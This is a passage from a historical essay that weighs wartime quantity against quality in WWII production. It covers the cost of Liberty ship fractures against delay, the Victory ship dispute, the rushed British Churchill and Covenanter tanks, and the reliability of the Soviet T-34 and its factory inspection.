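A delay would have kept more ships out of service as production grew. If every Liberty had arrived a month late, the Allies would have had roughly 120 fewer at the end of June 1943, or about 1.3 million deadweight tons less shipping. That is more than the net loss the Commission reported for the whole preceding year.

The ships' cargoes give some idea of what the missing tonnage would have meant. The Truman Committee surveyed operators of 1,419 Liberties and estimated that the ships had carried about 30 million tons by January 1944, not counting shuttle trips for the Army and Navy in combat areas. They took weapons to Britain, the Persian Gulf and the North African campaign. The committee also credited converted Liberties with carrying more than 800,000 troops who would not otherwise have reached the fighting fronts.

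These claims deserve some skepticism. The Commission was praising its own work when it wrote that winning the war had come to depend on building ships. The committee did not explain how it knew that the 800,000 troops could not have travelled some other way. Neither showed that a particular landing or campaign would have failed if the Liberties had come a month later, and a shortage of cargo space might sometimes have changed only where supplies piled up.

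Officials also did not always treat cargo ships as the most urgent need. In July 1942 the Commission cancelled a huge yard that the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins was setting up in New Orleans, because there was not enough steel for it. The yard was supposed to build 195 Liberties on moving assembly lines in 1943. The Commission also assigned several yards to landing ships and small aircraft carriers. An extra Liberty was clearly valuable in 1942, but so were the other things the same steel could make.

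### The break-even delay

Thompson did not calculate a break-even delay, but his assumptions about repairs allow a rough estimate. He assumed that a class I fracture put a ship out of service for two months and took 150,000 hours of labour to repair, and that a class II fracture put it out of service for one month and took 50,000 hours. He admitted that evidence was scarce and that he was relying on "creative guesswork".

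With 103 ships in the first group and 291 in the second, the lost service comes to

103 × 2 + 291 × 1 = 497 ship-months

where a ship-month is one ship in service for one month. Delaying all of the roughly 2,700 Liberties by a month would have cost 2,700 ship-months. The break-even delay is therefore 497 ÷ 2,700, or 0.18 of a month, which is about six days.

This leaves out about 30 million hours of repair labour. The same labour could have built about 63 more ships at the 475,000 hours Calship needed for its last Liberty. If each had served for 30 months, the average in Thompson's sample, they would have added about 1,895 ship-months. Including those ship-months raises the break-even delay to about 27 days.

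The higher figure probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because it assumes that every hour spent on repairs could have gone into new ships. Yards also needed steel and engines, and by 1943 these were likely to run out before labour or building berths did.

Both figures count each fractured ship once. Thompson mentions more than a thousand fracture incidents, with up to five on a single ship, so some ships went back for repair repeatedly. The table shows the effect if each of the roughly 600 extra incidents also took a ship out of service for a month. It ends with a deliberately unrealistic case in which all 394 ships were lost on their first day.

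| What the estimate includes | Ship-months lost | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| One repair for each fractured ship | 497 | about 6 days |
| A further month for each repeat fracture | about 1,100 | about 12 days |
| One repair for each ship, plus the ships that repair labour could have built | about 2,390 | about 27 days |
| All 394 fractured ships lost on their first day | 11,820 | about 4.4 months |

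Even if every Liberty with a serious crack had sunk on delivery, the fleet would have lost less service than it would have from a six-month delay. That case is absurd, but it sets an upper limit on the service lost to cracks, so no plausible adjustment to Thompson's guesses could justify waiting that long in terms of cargo.

All of these figures also hold only if waiting would have removed every fracture. Thompson estimates that the 1943 design changes cut the risk at Calship from one third to about one tenth, a reduction of about 70 per cent. If a pause in 1941 had somehow produced the same changes, the break-even delay would have been about four days on the lowest estimate, or 19 days with repair labour included.

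The Liberty ship *Thomas Hooker* entered service in August 1942 and sailed to Britain. It made two round trips from there to North Africa, where a bomb blew it against a concrete dock. In March 1943 its plating cracked in a gale and the crew abandoned it. A sound ship delivered seven months later would have been more useful by the end of the war, but would have carried nothing to Africa that winter. The Commission would also have had to delay thousands of ships that never broke to spare a few like the *Thomas Hooker*.

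In February 1943 the *New York Journal of Commerce* wrote that a ship was worth "practically nil" if it cracked after one or two trips and had to spend 30 to 60 days in a repair yard. But a ship that lost 60 days out of 30 months would still have been available 93 per cent of the time. Across the fleet, 497 ship-months is about 0.6 per cent of the service that 2,700 ships would have given in 30 months each. The American Bureau of Shipping added more capacity than that on paper when it calculated that each Liberty could safely carry 430 tons more than its designers had allowed, an increase of about 4 per cent.

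Thompson reports that the expected cost of fractures was "never greater than 3 percent of the initial labor requirements". This figure is easy to misread, because he seems to mean the labour that went into Calship's first ship, which took 1.73 million hours. Three per cent of that is about 52,000 hours, or 11 per cent of the labour in the yard's last Liberty. The expected cost for a typical late ship was lower than this ceiling. For a 475,000-hour ship with a one-in-three chance of fracture, his assumptions give about 34,000 hours, or 7 per cent, which is a noticeable loss but hardly a reason to stop building.

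These sums leave out the deaths the defects caused, the cargo that went down with the ships, and the time that about 1,000 Liberties spent having crack-stopping slots cut in their decks. They also treat a sunken ship as if it had returned to service after two months. Correcting for this would lengthen the break-even delay by less than three days, even if all eight welded ships lost to fractures had been Liberties and each had lost a full 30 months of service.

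Deaths could matter more than lost ship-months. By the official counts, fractures killed a few dozen seamen at most, but late cargo might also have led to deaths among soldiers and civilians, and no one can say how many. Comparing ship-months also gives 1942 and 1945 equal weight, although a ship was worth more in 1942. This difference favours early delivery, because a delay takes away the first months of a ship's service, while most cracks came later.

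Land told the Truman Committee that riveted ships also needed constant repairs because they leaked and lost rivets. If so, some of the repair time would have been necessary even with riveting, and the disadvantage of welding was smaller. But Land was defending his own programme, and he admitted that his records of failed riveted ships were incomplete.

The most serious objection to the calculation is that a design pause need not have delayed deliveries by the same amount. Calship's builders broke ground in January 1941 and laid the first keel in late May. The draughtsmen could have rounded the hatch corners during those four months without losing any ship-months. The break-even figures therefore show that a long stoppage would have been wrong, but they are not a reason to accept faults that someone could have corrected while the yards were still under construction.

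### The Victory ship: when to stop building the inferior type

By late 1942 the Maritime Commission wanted to replace the Liberty with the Victory ship, which would carry about as much but travel at 15 knots or more. The designers also improved hull details to reduce the risk of cracking. Naval Gazing's *Victory Ships* (2022) describes the dispute that followed over whether the country could now give up building the ship it knew how to build fastest.

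The War Production Board, which managed scarce industrial materials, wanted more Liberties. Its head of shipbuilding, William Gibbs, who had helped choose the design in 1941, argued that Liberties would provide more tonnage because the yards would not have to retool. The Commission replied that steel was now the main limit on production, so it made sense to use extra labour to turn the available steel into ships that would deliver more cargo with fewer sailors.

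Both arguments could be right, depending on the route. If ships spend 30 days in port on each round trip, a 3,000-mile Atlantic crossing and return takes about 53 days at 11 knots and 47 at 15, so the faster ship makes about 13 per cent more trips a year. On a 7,000-mile Pacific crossing the gain is about 20 per cent. In a convoy of slow ships the gain disappears, because the faster ship has to keep to their speed. The Victory was therefore the better choice if yards were short of steel and most ships sailed alone across the Pacific, but Gibbs had the better case if yards were short of building time and most ships sailed in Atlantic convoys.

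Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Gibbs's firm had a contract that paid it a fee for each Liberty. The Commission had wanted faster ships since before the war and hoped to sell them to American companies afterwards. It also used Gibbs's own argument against him when he tried to cut production of the C-type ships as well, answering that yards had already tooled up for those and were building them quickly.

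The dispute wasted time. For several months the War Production Board refused to approve the new equipment that yards needed, until Roosevelt took the Commission's side. The two agencies then fought over turbines, although the Board helped produce one for the Victory that was simpler and easier to make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff settled the matter in the Commission's favour in August 1943.

Oregon laid the first Victory keel in November 1943, on a berth that a Liberty had just left. The ship took 102 days to deliver, when an average Liberty took about 42. But the yard's first Liberty had taken 226 days, and its 28th Victory took only 61. The Commission also had yards change over gradually. Its plan for 1944 still included about 800 Liberties, alongside 1,100 faster ships, about 340 of them Victories.

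The Commission could justify this change in 1943 because, unlike in 1941, turbines were becoming available, the yards had trained their workers, and the Allies were replacing their losses. A few weeks of lower output were therefore less dangerous than they would have been in early 1942, when a pause to build better ships would have come during the worst of the sinkings.

Naval Gazing counts 413 Victory ships of the basic cargo version, many of which arrived too late to do much in the war. That partly supports Gibbs, who wanted tonnage at once, but officials in the summer of 1943 did not know that the war would end two years later. If it had lasted until 1947, the faster ships would have had much longer to justify the change.

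## British tanks ordered from the drawing board after Dunkirk

Unlike Liberty ships, which were useful on every voyage whatever the enemy did, many of the tanks Britain ordered in 1940 were mainly insurance against a German invasion that never came. Two models, the Churchill and the Covenanter, went into production before anyone had tested them properly. The Churchill, a slow, thickly armoured infantry tank meant to accompany foot soldiers, broke down constantly at first but became a good tank. The Covenanter, a faster cruiser tank with thinner armour, overheated, and hardly any of the 1,770 built ever saw battle.

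### The summer of 1940

The British army left behind most of the tanks it had sent to France. Factories delivered only 1,379 tanks in the whole of 1940, so they could not replace the losses quickly. In response, the Cabinet's Defence Committee decided on 19 June that the army should have as many weapons as possible, even at the expense of quality, according to *British tank production, 1934-1945* (Coombs, 2011), a doctoral thesis based on government and company archives.

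Ministers were clearly planning for an invasion within months. A new advisory Tank Board had just told them that Britain was building too many types of tank and that the army should state its needs through one experienced officer. They agreed, but only if the reforms did not interfere with production for the next three or four months. The government told the Commons of "the fundamental necessity of expanding current production to the utmost" (Hansard, 1940).

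Yet aircraft and anti-aircraft guns had priority over tanks, and in August the prime minister, Winston Churchill, wrote that if he had to choose he "would sacrifice the Tank". Fighters might stop the Germans from crossing the Channel, whereas tanks would be useful only after the Germans had landed.

The soldiers wanted something different from the ministers. Major-General Vyvyan Pope, just back from the fighting in France, asked the Tank Board for thicker armour, a good gun and "absolute reliability". In November the prime minister wrote that it was "better to have any serviceable tank than none at all", a remark Coombs takes from the official history of British weapons design by Postan, Hay and Scott (1964). That is hard to dispute, but it applies only to serviceable tanks, and one that breaks down on the way to the beach is not much better than none.

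The same preference for numbers decided which gun the tanks would carry. The army wanted a new six-pounder, but switching to it would have meant losing 600 of the older two-pounders to gain 100 of the new guns. With an invasion possible at any time, the 600 two-pounders were probably worth more, but choosing them left British tanks with the weaker gun for longer.

### The Churchill: one year from specification to delivery

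The Churchill developed from the A20, a tank that the Belfast shipbuilder Harland & Wolff had designed for shelled ground and trenches like those of the First World War. The A20 needed a better engine, and the car manufacturer Vauxhall proposed one made from two six-cylinder truck engines. According to the history site Tank Archives (2023), the proposal was so attractive that Vauxhall was given the contract for the whole tank.

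Vauxhall received a revised specification in June 1940, with instructions to start production within a year. It completed the design in July, had prototypes by December and delivered the first production tanks in June 1941. The period of about six months between prototype and delivery was enough to discover many faults but not to correct them all.

Vauxhall admitted the tank's faults to the army in a leaflet that came with the user handbook. The company wrote that fighting vehicles were urgently needed and that it had instructions to "proceed with the vehicle as it is rather than hold up production". It promised to put right all the "things which we know are not as they should be". The admission protected Vauxhall's reputation by making clear that somebody else had decided not to wait, but it also helped the crews, because the handbook described the known faults and how to work around them.

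Tank Archives (2017) reproduces a list of faults and interim instructions, which warns that a cast-iron clutch cover could crack and injure people. Crews were to inspect the cover often and take the tank off the road if they found a crack. A warning like this makes a defect less dangerous, but the army still loses the use of any tank with a cracked cover until the new part arrives.

The early Churchills had many such faults. The engine was underpowered and hard to reach, and in one exercise in 1942 a single tank needed five new gearboxes. On 15 January 1942, 42 per cent of all Churchills were off the road. Major-General Ronald Weeks of the War Office called the figure "appalling" because most of the tanks were new and almost all the breakdowns came from design defects. He refused to order more without an assurance that they would be fit for battle.

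In July 1942 the Department of Tank Design ran several types of British tank in a 1,000-mile trial and recorded how far each went before a fault stopped it or took at least three hours to repair. Coombs reports that a rework programme to correct the Churchill's faults had doubled the distance it could cover before its engine or transmission failed. It still failed after far fewer miles than the two older infantry tanks, the Matilda and the Valentine.

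The Churchill fought at Dieppe in August 1942, and a few fought successfully at El Alamein that October. Later versions served in Tunisia, Italy and north-west Europe. The Mark VII of 1944 had frontal armour 152 mm thick, compared with 102 mm on the first tanks. Army engineers also turned the roomy hull into many kinds of specialist vehicle. The army kept Churchills in service until 1952.

### The Covenanter: a fault in the layout

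The War Office ordered the first 100 Covenanters in April 1939, more than a year before Dunkirk and before anyone had built a prototype, because it expected a war and did not want to wait. The tank's designer, the London, Midland and Scottish Railway, had never designed a fighting vehicle before.

The cooling fault followed from the decision to make the tank low and hard to see. A low hull needed a flat engine, so the manufacturer Henry Meadows designed one with its cylinders lying flat, six on each side. This engine was too wide to leave room beside it for the radiators, so the designers put them at the front, next to the driver, and ran pipes to them from the engine at the back. The system cooled the engine poorly, and the hot pipes heated the crew compartment.

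The designers had tried this arrangement in a mock-up, and the first pilot model passed its tests in 1940, but the second overheated. By June 1940 the government had ordered 852 Covenanters.

Few of these tanks could have helped to repel an invasion in 1940. Leyland Motors, which received its first order in September 1939, had to build a new factory. Snow, shortages and bombing delayed the work, and the company's first tank appeared in December 1940, 15 months after the order. Coombs gives the Covenanter's share of total tank output as 15.4 per cent in 1941 and 11.4 per cent in 1942, or about 745 and 983 tanks. That leaves only about 40 built in 1940 and January 1943 combined.

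Engineers kept modifying the Covenanter's cooling system, and in August 1941 Leyland slowed its assembly line to prepare for the changes. But the army considered most versions unfit for hot countries, and in 1941 and 1942 British tanks were fighting mainly in North Africa. Armoured divisions trained on Covenanters in Britain and exchanged them for other tanks before going to the front. A handful went to the desert for trials, and most of the others sent overseas were bridge-layers, which carried a folding bridge instead of a gun. By early 1944 the army had declared the Covenanter obsolete.

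### Were the orders worth placing?

The orders were not a mistake simply because the Germans stayed away. Let *p* be the chance of an invasion before sound tanks could arrive, *B* the harm that faulty tanks would prevent if it came, and *C* the extra cost of building tanks with faults. Ordering early is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > *C*

If the harm prevented would be twenty times the extra cost, a chance of invasion above 5 per cent would justify the order. British ministers in June 1940 would surely have put the chance higher.

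However, *p* has to cover the period when the tanks would exist. Neither type could arrive in numbers before 1941, so the orders did almost nothing about the danger in the autumn of 1940. They were insurance against an invasion in 1941 or later. They were still reasonable, because nobody in London could have known that Germany would attack the Soviet Union in June 1941, the month the first Churchills left the factory.

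The Covenanter's main fault, overheating, would also have mattered much less on a short drive through southern England during an invasion than in the Libyan desert. The least reliable tank in the 1942 trial was the Crusader, a related cruiser that the army was already using in Africa. With 42 per cent of Churchills off the road, the other 58 per cent could still have moved, at least for a while, which was a great improvement if the alternative was to have no tanks in those months.

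Vauxhall, though, could have built Valentines instead of Churchills. British officials had also considered making the new heavy infantry tank in Canada, but in June 1940 the General Staff dropped that plan and ordered 300 Valentines there, because the first production model had performed satisfactorily and suited rapid production. So the army's leaders knew of a safer choice at the time.

Building Valentines at Vauxhall might not have produced tanks any sooner. Even Vickers, an experienced tank builder, had needed 13 months to deliver its first Valentine, and firms that took on the Covenanter or the Crusader needed 14 to 16. Vauxhall delivered the Churchill in about a year. The Valentine would have been more dependable, but its armour was only 65 mm thick. The government could risk ordering a heavier tank because it had about 1,600 Valentines and 1,600 Matildas on order by June 1940, and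 the army would have had those if the Churchill had failed.

The Covenanter was a worse bet because its fault was harder to correct. Mechanics could replace a clutch cover in a finished tank, but they could not easily make room for radiators beside an engine that filled the compartment. The Covenanter's suspension was also already at its weight limit, so the army could not add much armour or a bigger gun later.

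### Why production continued

The danger of invasion fell sharply once most of the German army was fighting in the Soviet Union. The British could still worry that the Soviets would collapse and the Germans would turn west again, but that was a weaker reason to accept bad tanks than the emergency of 1940. Covenanter production still continued for another 19 months, until January 1943. More than half of all Covenanters were built in 1942. At the basic price of £6,840 each, that year's tanks cost about £6.7 million.

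The officials in charge knew that the Covenanter was a poor tank. In August 1941 the Tank Board, which by then had the power to make decisions, called it the "least satisfactory" tank in production and wanted to be rid of it as soon as possible. At the same time, Leyland had instructions to increase its deliveries to 40 a month.

The Ministry of Supply argued in its defence that it had to avoid a "gap in production". If a factory ran out of work before the next design was ready, the government could send its workers elsewhere, and the factory might not get them back. Sir Miles Thomas, whose Nuffield organisation managed production of the Crusader, warned in August 1942 that losing skilled people during a changeover would be "an appalling tragedy". The army was also short of cruisers. It wanted them to make up more than two-thirds of the tank programme, but they were only 29 per cent of output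 in 1941.

Coombs finds this defence largely persuasive and argues that other historians have given too little attention to how cancelling a tank would have affected labour, materials and output. The defence does justify continuing production for a few months. The Covenanter was also useful for training, since crews could learn gunnery, radio and manoeuvre in a tank they would never take into battle. But the army already had about 750 of them by the end of 1941, and it is much harder to believe that training required another thousand.

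Continuing Covenanter production also caused some of the delay it was supposed to prevent. When Leyland was due to switch to the Centaur, a newer cruiser, its suppliers changed to Centaur parts before they had delivered the last Covenanter parts. Unfinished Covenanters sat on the factory floor and held up the expansion of Centaur production for two months.

There were other ways to keep skilled workers. When Ruston & Hornsby was running down Matilda production, it lent workers to a nearby firm that was building Crusaders, and took them back when its own next tank was ready. Factories could also have made more spare parts. In September 1941, 28 per cent of the army's tanks in Britain were unfit for action, but the prime minister thought the figure should never exceed 10 per cent. Reaching his target would have added 180 working tanks for every 1,000 in the force, about as many as Leyland could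 build in five months at its best rate. Assembly workers could not have made every missing part, and some of the unfit tanks needed more than parts, but even a fraction of that gain would have been more useful than another batch of Covenanters.

As with the change from the Liberty to the Victory ship, the hard part was judging when the successor was ready enough to stop building the older model. The Churchill shows how easily that judgment can go wrong. In January 1942 the ministry wanted 1,000 more Churchills, beyond the original 3,000, just to avoid a break in production. The General Staff said it could not use them, and the two sides settled on 500. A year later the replacement, the Cromwell, was late, so the War Cabinet approved another 500, with improvements. British factories eventually built about 5,640 Churchills, and the later ones were among the best.

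Weeks was still right to object to the order in January 1942, when nearly half of the existing Churchills could not move. The later orders were easier to justify because engineers had by then shown that they could correct many of the tank's faults through rework. The ministry never had that justification for continuing with the Covenanter.

### Criticism in Parliament

Members of Parliament complained about British tanks for much of the war, and the government usually answered that the problem was under control. Hansard's *Tanks production and equipment* records Rear-Admiral Beamish asking, after more than two years of criticism, for a Select Committee to investigate and report in secret session. Churchill replied, without defending the earlier tanks, that he was "not anxious at the present time", because American supplies were excellent and British production was now satisfactory.

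Richard Stokes, a Labour MP, was the most persistent critic. According to Hansard (1944), he told the Commons in March 1944 that officers who had fought in North Africa and Italy considered British tanks inadequate. Churchill rejected the charge and promised that British armies would next take the field with equipment at least equal to any other country's. He had an interest in saying so because the Germans could also read his answer. He also acknowledged having an advance copy of a Select Committee report on the subject, which the government kept secret.

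After the war Stokes went further, claiming that "gross inefficiency" in tank production had caused the deaths of thousands of young men and wasted hundreds of millions of pounds (Hansard, 1945). The Covenanter can account for only a small part of those losses. Even at its higher early price of £12,000, all 1,770 would have cost about £21 million, and the tank hardly fought, so few of its crews can have died in battle.

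Stokes had a stronger case against the tanks that did fight. In June 1942 General Claude Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, complained that workers were still assembling new Crusaders carelessly. Nuts on oil and water joints were loose, and each tank in one batch needed about 200 hours of work before it was fit for battle. Tightening a nut in the factory takes moments, so the carelessness saved almost no time.

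In July 1946 the government published two secret Select Committee reports on tanks and ministers' wartime replies to them (Hansard, 1946). The government had good reason to hide the weaknesses of British tanks from the Germans during the war, but secrecy also made it easier for the ministry to keep building a tank that its own board wanted to stop, because most people who might have objected did not know how bad it was.

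## The Soviet T-34 and tanks built for a short life

British crews hardly ever took the Covenanter into battle, but the T-34, the Soviet army's main medium tank, fought from the German invasion of June 1941 until the end of the war. The Germans destroyed it in huge numbers, and many people conclude that it did not need to be reliable. Tank Archives' *The Myth of the Disposable T-34* (2024) describes this belief as common and disputes it. People who hold it argue that a tank doesn't need an engine that lasts for years if an anti-tank gun will wreck it within a week. The same reasoning had made a five-year life acceptable in a Liberty ship.

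### How much durability is worth

The argument is easiest to test as a calculation. Suppose that a tank drives an average of *m* kilometres at the front before the enemy destroys it, that the danger is the same in every kilometre, and that its weakest part fails after *L* kilometres. The distance it can expect to cover before one or the other happens is

*m* × (1 − e^(−*L*/*m*))

Chris Intel Corner's *WWII Myths* (2012), a blog article that sets out to debunk the T-34's reputation, gives figures for both. It puts the tank's average life at the front in 1942 at 66 km. It also cites Fedorenko, the head of the army's armoured directorate, as saying that T-34s averaged no more than 200 km before needing an overhaul. The table uses 66 km for *m* and tries several values of *L*. The last column adds a 100 km march to the front, which causes wear but doesn't expose the tank to enemy fire.

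| Distance at which the weakest part fails | Expected distance at the front, no march | Expected distance at the front after a 100 km march |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 35 km | 0 |
| 100 km | 51 km | 0 |
| 200 km | 63 km | 51 km |
| 400 km | 66 km | 65 km |

The argument for the disposable tank is strong if the tank doesn't have to march to the battle. Doubling the life of its weakest part from 200 km to 400 km then gains only 3 km, because the enemy has usually destroyed the tank by that point. With a march, the same improvement gains 14 km, and a tank whose gearbox fails after 80 km never reaches the fighting. Until somebody repairs it, the army gets no use from the steel, the labour or the crew's training.

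The US Army tested a T-34 that covered 343 km in 72.5 hours of running, or about 4.7 km per hour. Chris Intel Corner says the average engine of 1941 lasted about 100 hours, which at that rate is some 470 km. Most tanks were lost well before they had gone that far, so a more durable engine would have added almost nothing. More durable gears and steering would have helped, since Stalin complained in 1942 that Soviet tanks needed repair after a march of only 50 to 80 km.

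Early engine failures are also easy to miss in an average. Tank Archives' *T-43 Reliability Trials* (2021) reproduces a report on prototypes of the T-43, a planned successor to the T-34 that used many of the same mass-produced parts. One prototype covered 2,669 km on its original clutch, but its first engine failed after 20 hours, when the water pump drive broke. At 4.7 km an hour, that engine would have lasted about 95 km. An army that expects to lose its tanks quickly can ignore the difference between a 150-hour engine and a 300-hour one, but it still has to eliminate engines that fail after 20 hours.

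### What the factories left out

Before the war, the Soviet army intended the T-34 to last. Engineers drove one of its forerunners 3,000 km, then another 1,230 km with extra weight to see how thicker armour would affect the machinery (Tank Archives, 2019). The engine had a 150-hour warranty. After trials of production tanks, army engineers asked for at least 250 hours, according to their list of demands reproduced in Tank Archives (2019).

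The German advance then forced the Soviet government to move its tank industry east. The largest producer of T-34s, factory No. 183, started again at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals with machinery from Kharkov and several other cities. Parts of the plant had no roof, and temperatures fell as low as −40°C. The factory had lost most of its workers, and women and children did much of the work. It completed 25 tanks in December 1941, and History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production* says their quality was not high.

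Designers made the tank easier to build. Between 1941 and 1943 they simplified 770 parts and eliminated more than 5,600, according to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site. Rubber was scarce, so factories replaced the rubber rims on the road wheels with steel. Paintwork was poor and many welds were crude.

According to Chris Intel Corner, the labour needed to build one tank fell from 8,000 hours in 1941 to 3,700 in 1943. The cost at factory No. 183 fell from 251,900 roubles to 136,600 over the same period (Tank Archives' *t 34 prices* (2018)). The hours are a better guide because the state set many of the prices behind the rouble figures.

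Poor workmanship does not account for this saving. *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945* (Harrison, 1989) cites a Soviet account in which labour per unit fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many branches of the munitions industry between 1941 and 1943. Long production runs explain much of that fall. The cheapest tanks did not have the most faults, either. In 1943 a T-34 from factory No. 174 cost about 50 per cent more than one from No. 183. Yet only 4.5 per cent of the tanks that No. 174 presented for inspection that August were free of defects, compared with 14 per cent of the tanks accepted from No. 183 over the year.

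Some of what the factories left out hardly mattered in a tank with a short life. Bad paint does not make a tank worse at fighting, and a part that designers have eliminated cannot break. But the case for a cheap finish does not apply to a badly hardened gear, which looks much like a good one until its teeth come off and can stop the tank before it has fought.

### Reliability from 1942 to 1945

The best evidence on quality comes from Soviet archives. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) uses them to study how the army bought its weapons, and it gives military inspectors' view of factory No. 183's record. The last row of the table adds the cost per tank from Tank Archives. From 1944, that cost is for the T-34-85, a version with a larger turret and gun.

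| Factory No. 183 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks free of defects | 7% | 14% | 29.4% | 49% |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Tanks needing a second test | 36% | 13.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Cost, thousand roubles | 162.1 | 136.6 | 142.1 | 135.4 |

In 1942 the factory was new and disorganised, so its tanks had many faults. They improved as the workers gained experience. Costs fell or held steady as quality improved, which suggests that the factory had not been accepting defects in order to build more tanks.

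A defect in this table could be anything from a loose fitting to a cracked gear, so a 330 km run for newly built T-34s was a better test of whether the tanks could reach a battle. Chris Intel Corner reports that only 10.1 per cent completed it in April 1943 and 7.7 per cent in June. The share stayed below half until October, when it reached 78 per cent. It fell to 57 per cent in November, then averaged 82 per cent from December 1943 to February 1944.

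These results come from a hostile source, though its defect figures for factory No. 183 match those that Markevich and Harrison found in the archives. If a tank is equally likely to fail in every kilometre, and a share *p* of tanks completes 330 km, then the share that completes a 100 km march is *p* raised to the power 100/330. If the results are right, that share would have risen from 50 per cent for the tanks of April 1943 to 94 per cent for those of the following winter. Almost twice as many tanks from each batch would have reached the front, which is the same gain as nearly doubling the factories' output.

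The real difference was probably smaller. Crews could have repaired some of the failures by the roadside, and if some faults showed up in the first few kilometres, the longer run would be a poor guide to reliability on a short march.

### The tank at Aberdeen

American engineers examined a T-34 at the US Army's proving ground at Aberdeen, Maryland, in 1942. A track broke after about 60 km, and after 343 km the engine failed beyond repair because dust had got past the air cleaner (Military Review's *Testing of the T-34 and KV at the Aberdeen Proving Ground*). The engineers also found that the gear teeth, which the factory had hardened badly, had broken up. They liked the tank's shape, gun, sights and diesel engine.

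Tank Archives' *Aberdeen* (2013) translates the Soviet reply, which blamed the Americans for not cleaning the filter. In heavy dust, the filter needed cleaning and oiling every two to three hours. Historians and bloggers still dispute whether a Soviet mechanic was there to do it. Even if the reply was correct, a filter that needs so much attention is a poor choice for exhausted crews in battle.

According to the reply, T-34s built from 1942 onwards had a better filter, which stopped 99.4 per cent of the dust instead of 79.6 per cent and so would have let through about one thirty-fourth as much. That seems a very large improvement from changing one component, but American engineers who later examined a T-34-85 built in 1945 still called its air cleaners "wholly inadequate".

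A single tank cannot show how reliable the type was, and it is unclear whether this one was better or worse than most. Military Review describes it as one of five reference samples that the factory was ordered to prepare for shipment, and Chris Intel Corner says that the builders used superior materials. Tank Archives (2013) argues that it was old and badly maintained. It travelled slightly more than 330 km, a distance that nine out of ten new T-34s failed to complete a year later, so it may well have been better than average.

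### Inspectors who objected and then accepted

By 1940 the Soviet defence ministry had more than 20,000 military inspectors and support staff in arms factories. During the war it rejected three proposals to merge its separate inspection services, although it needed officers at the front. Soviet leaders would have had little reason to pay for inspection if they had thought of the T-34 as disposable.

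Markevich and Harrison explain why the army wanted its own inspectors in the factories. Each factory had a quality department, but it answered to the director, whose bonus depended on meeting a production target. The army could not switch suppliers, because the state had given it no other. Its inspectors were the main check on quality, since the defence ministry paid them and they could refuse a tank.

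Army inspectors rarely refused a tank for good. In July 1943 the army accepted 99 per cent of the tanks the industry supplied, many of them after repairs and a second test. The inspectors needed tanks as badly as the factories needed to deliver them, so they settled for correcting the worst faults. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* cites Arsenii Ermolov's study of the tank industry for the results of this practice at factory No. 183. In the summer of 1942, the inspector there found that units were reporting one in ten new tanks as needing repair, and he believed they reported only a quarter of the actual defects.

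The standard test was also too short. Wartime rules reproduced in Tank Archives (2015) required every T-34 to drive 5 km before acceptance, which would seldom reveal a gear that would fail after 50 km. Driving one tank in every hundred for 330 km would have shown the army which factories were sending out bad gearboxes. This would have added an average of only 3.3 km per tank, whereas driving every tank that far would have used up fuel and much of the machinery's life.

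Front-line units complained constantly. In the summer of 1942, twelve tank brigades near Stalingrad lost 326 of their 400 tanks in six days, about 260 of them to mechanical trouble, according to an order from Stalin quoted by Chris Intel Corner. Stalin thought so many breakdowns implausible and suspected the crews of sabotaging their tanks to avoid fighting. His order required technicians to examine any tank that left the battlefield with a supposed fault, and suspects were to be sent to punishment units.

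By September Stalin was blaming the machines as well. Chris Intel Corner's *Comrade Stalin on the T-34 tank* (2015) quotes a speech by Kotin, the chief designer of the KV heavy tank, to a conference at the Urals factory. Kotin said that Stalin had compared the T-34's drive unfavourably with the German Panzer III's and ordered engineers and factory directors to correct the defects quickly. Kotin listed weak final drives and wheel cranks among the main faults, but he also blamed "negligence" and careless assembly. He said the defects continued despite the orders.

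The pass rates of the following spring suggest that he was right to worry. The army made 77 complaints about cracked tank hulls in April and May 1943. Most new tanks did not complete the long run until more than a year after Stalin's order, so the improvement owed at least as much to gradual work in the factories as to pressure from above.

The inspectors were more relaxed about deadlines. Managers often reported tanks as finished when they were still on the assembly line, and at the Uralmash factory in late 1942 the inspector accepted most of these false reports. *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator*, a study of the same market, concludes that the eventual compromise sacrificed quantity to restore quality, and that both sides had to hide it from Stalin. The army's own buyers thus accepted some delay in exchange for fewer defects, the opposite of the trade-off in the disposable-tank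 argument.

### Breakdowns on the march and deaths in battle

Estimates of how many tanks broke down before fighting vary widely. A Soviet document in Tank Archives (2014) records 148 losses of T-34s, 44 of them (30 per cent) on the march. The share was 14 per cent for the KV and 41 per cent for the British Matilda. These are shares of losses, not breakdown rates, so a type that did little fighting would look worse than it was. Chris Intel Corner reports that the 5th Guards Tank Army lost 31.5 per cent of its tanks on its march to the battle of Prokhorovka in July 1943. Ermolov attributes only 12 per cent of all wartime tank losses to technical faults, though the share was higher in 1942 and 1943.

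The Soviet army counted a tank as lost even if it was back in action within days. Of the 148 lost T-34s, repair bases fixed 102, another 16 were sent away for major repairs, and only 30 were beyond repair. A breakdown therefore usually put a tank out of action temporarily, and the calculation at the start of this section overstates the losses by treating breakdowns as permanent. This assumption is more accurate for a retreating army, which has to abandon whatever it cannot tow. Kotin complained that tanks sometimes stayed behind in enemy territory "because of some little things".

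The argument is also circular, because the T-34 survived only 66 km in 1942 partly as a result of its faults. A tank is more likely to be destroyed if it breaks down in front of an anti-tank gun, or if its commander cannot see out properly, has no radio and has to aim the gun himself. A planner who takes the short life as given and cuts quality to match may shorten it further.

The crew mattered more than the tank, and they were not disposable even if its engine was. An American study from the Korean War, which Chris Intel Corner cites, found that a shot that penetrated a T-34-85 usually destroyed the tank and caused casualties among 75 per cent of its crew, compared with 18 per cent in an American Sherman. With five men in each, that is almost four casualties against about one. Most of this difference came from the T-34's cramped layout, with fuel tanks beside the crew, which more careful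 assembly would not have changed. But bad welds and cracked armour could only have added to the danger.

### Fewer tanks, but better ones

The trial results allow a rough estimate of how much output would have been worth giving up for reliability. If 50 per cent of the tanks built in April 1943 could complete a 100 km march, and better ones would have managed 94 per cent, then as many tanks would have reached the battle from 53 good ones as from 100 bad ones. The factories could therefore have cut production by up to 47 per cent without reducing the number that arrived. By the winter, even perfect reliability would have justified a cut of only about 6 per cent.

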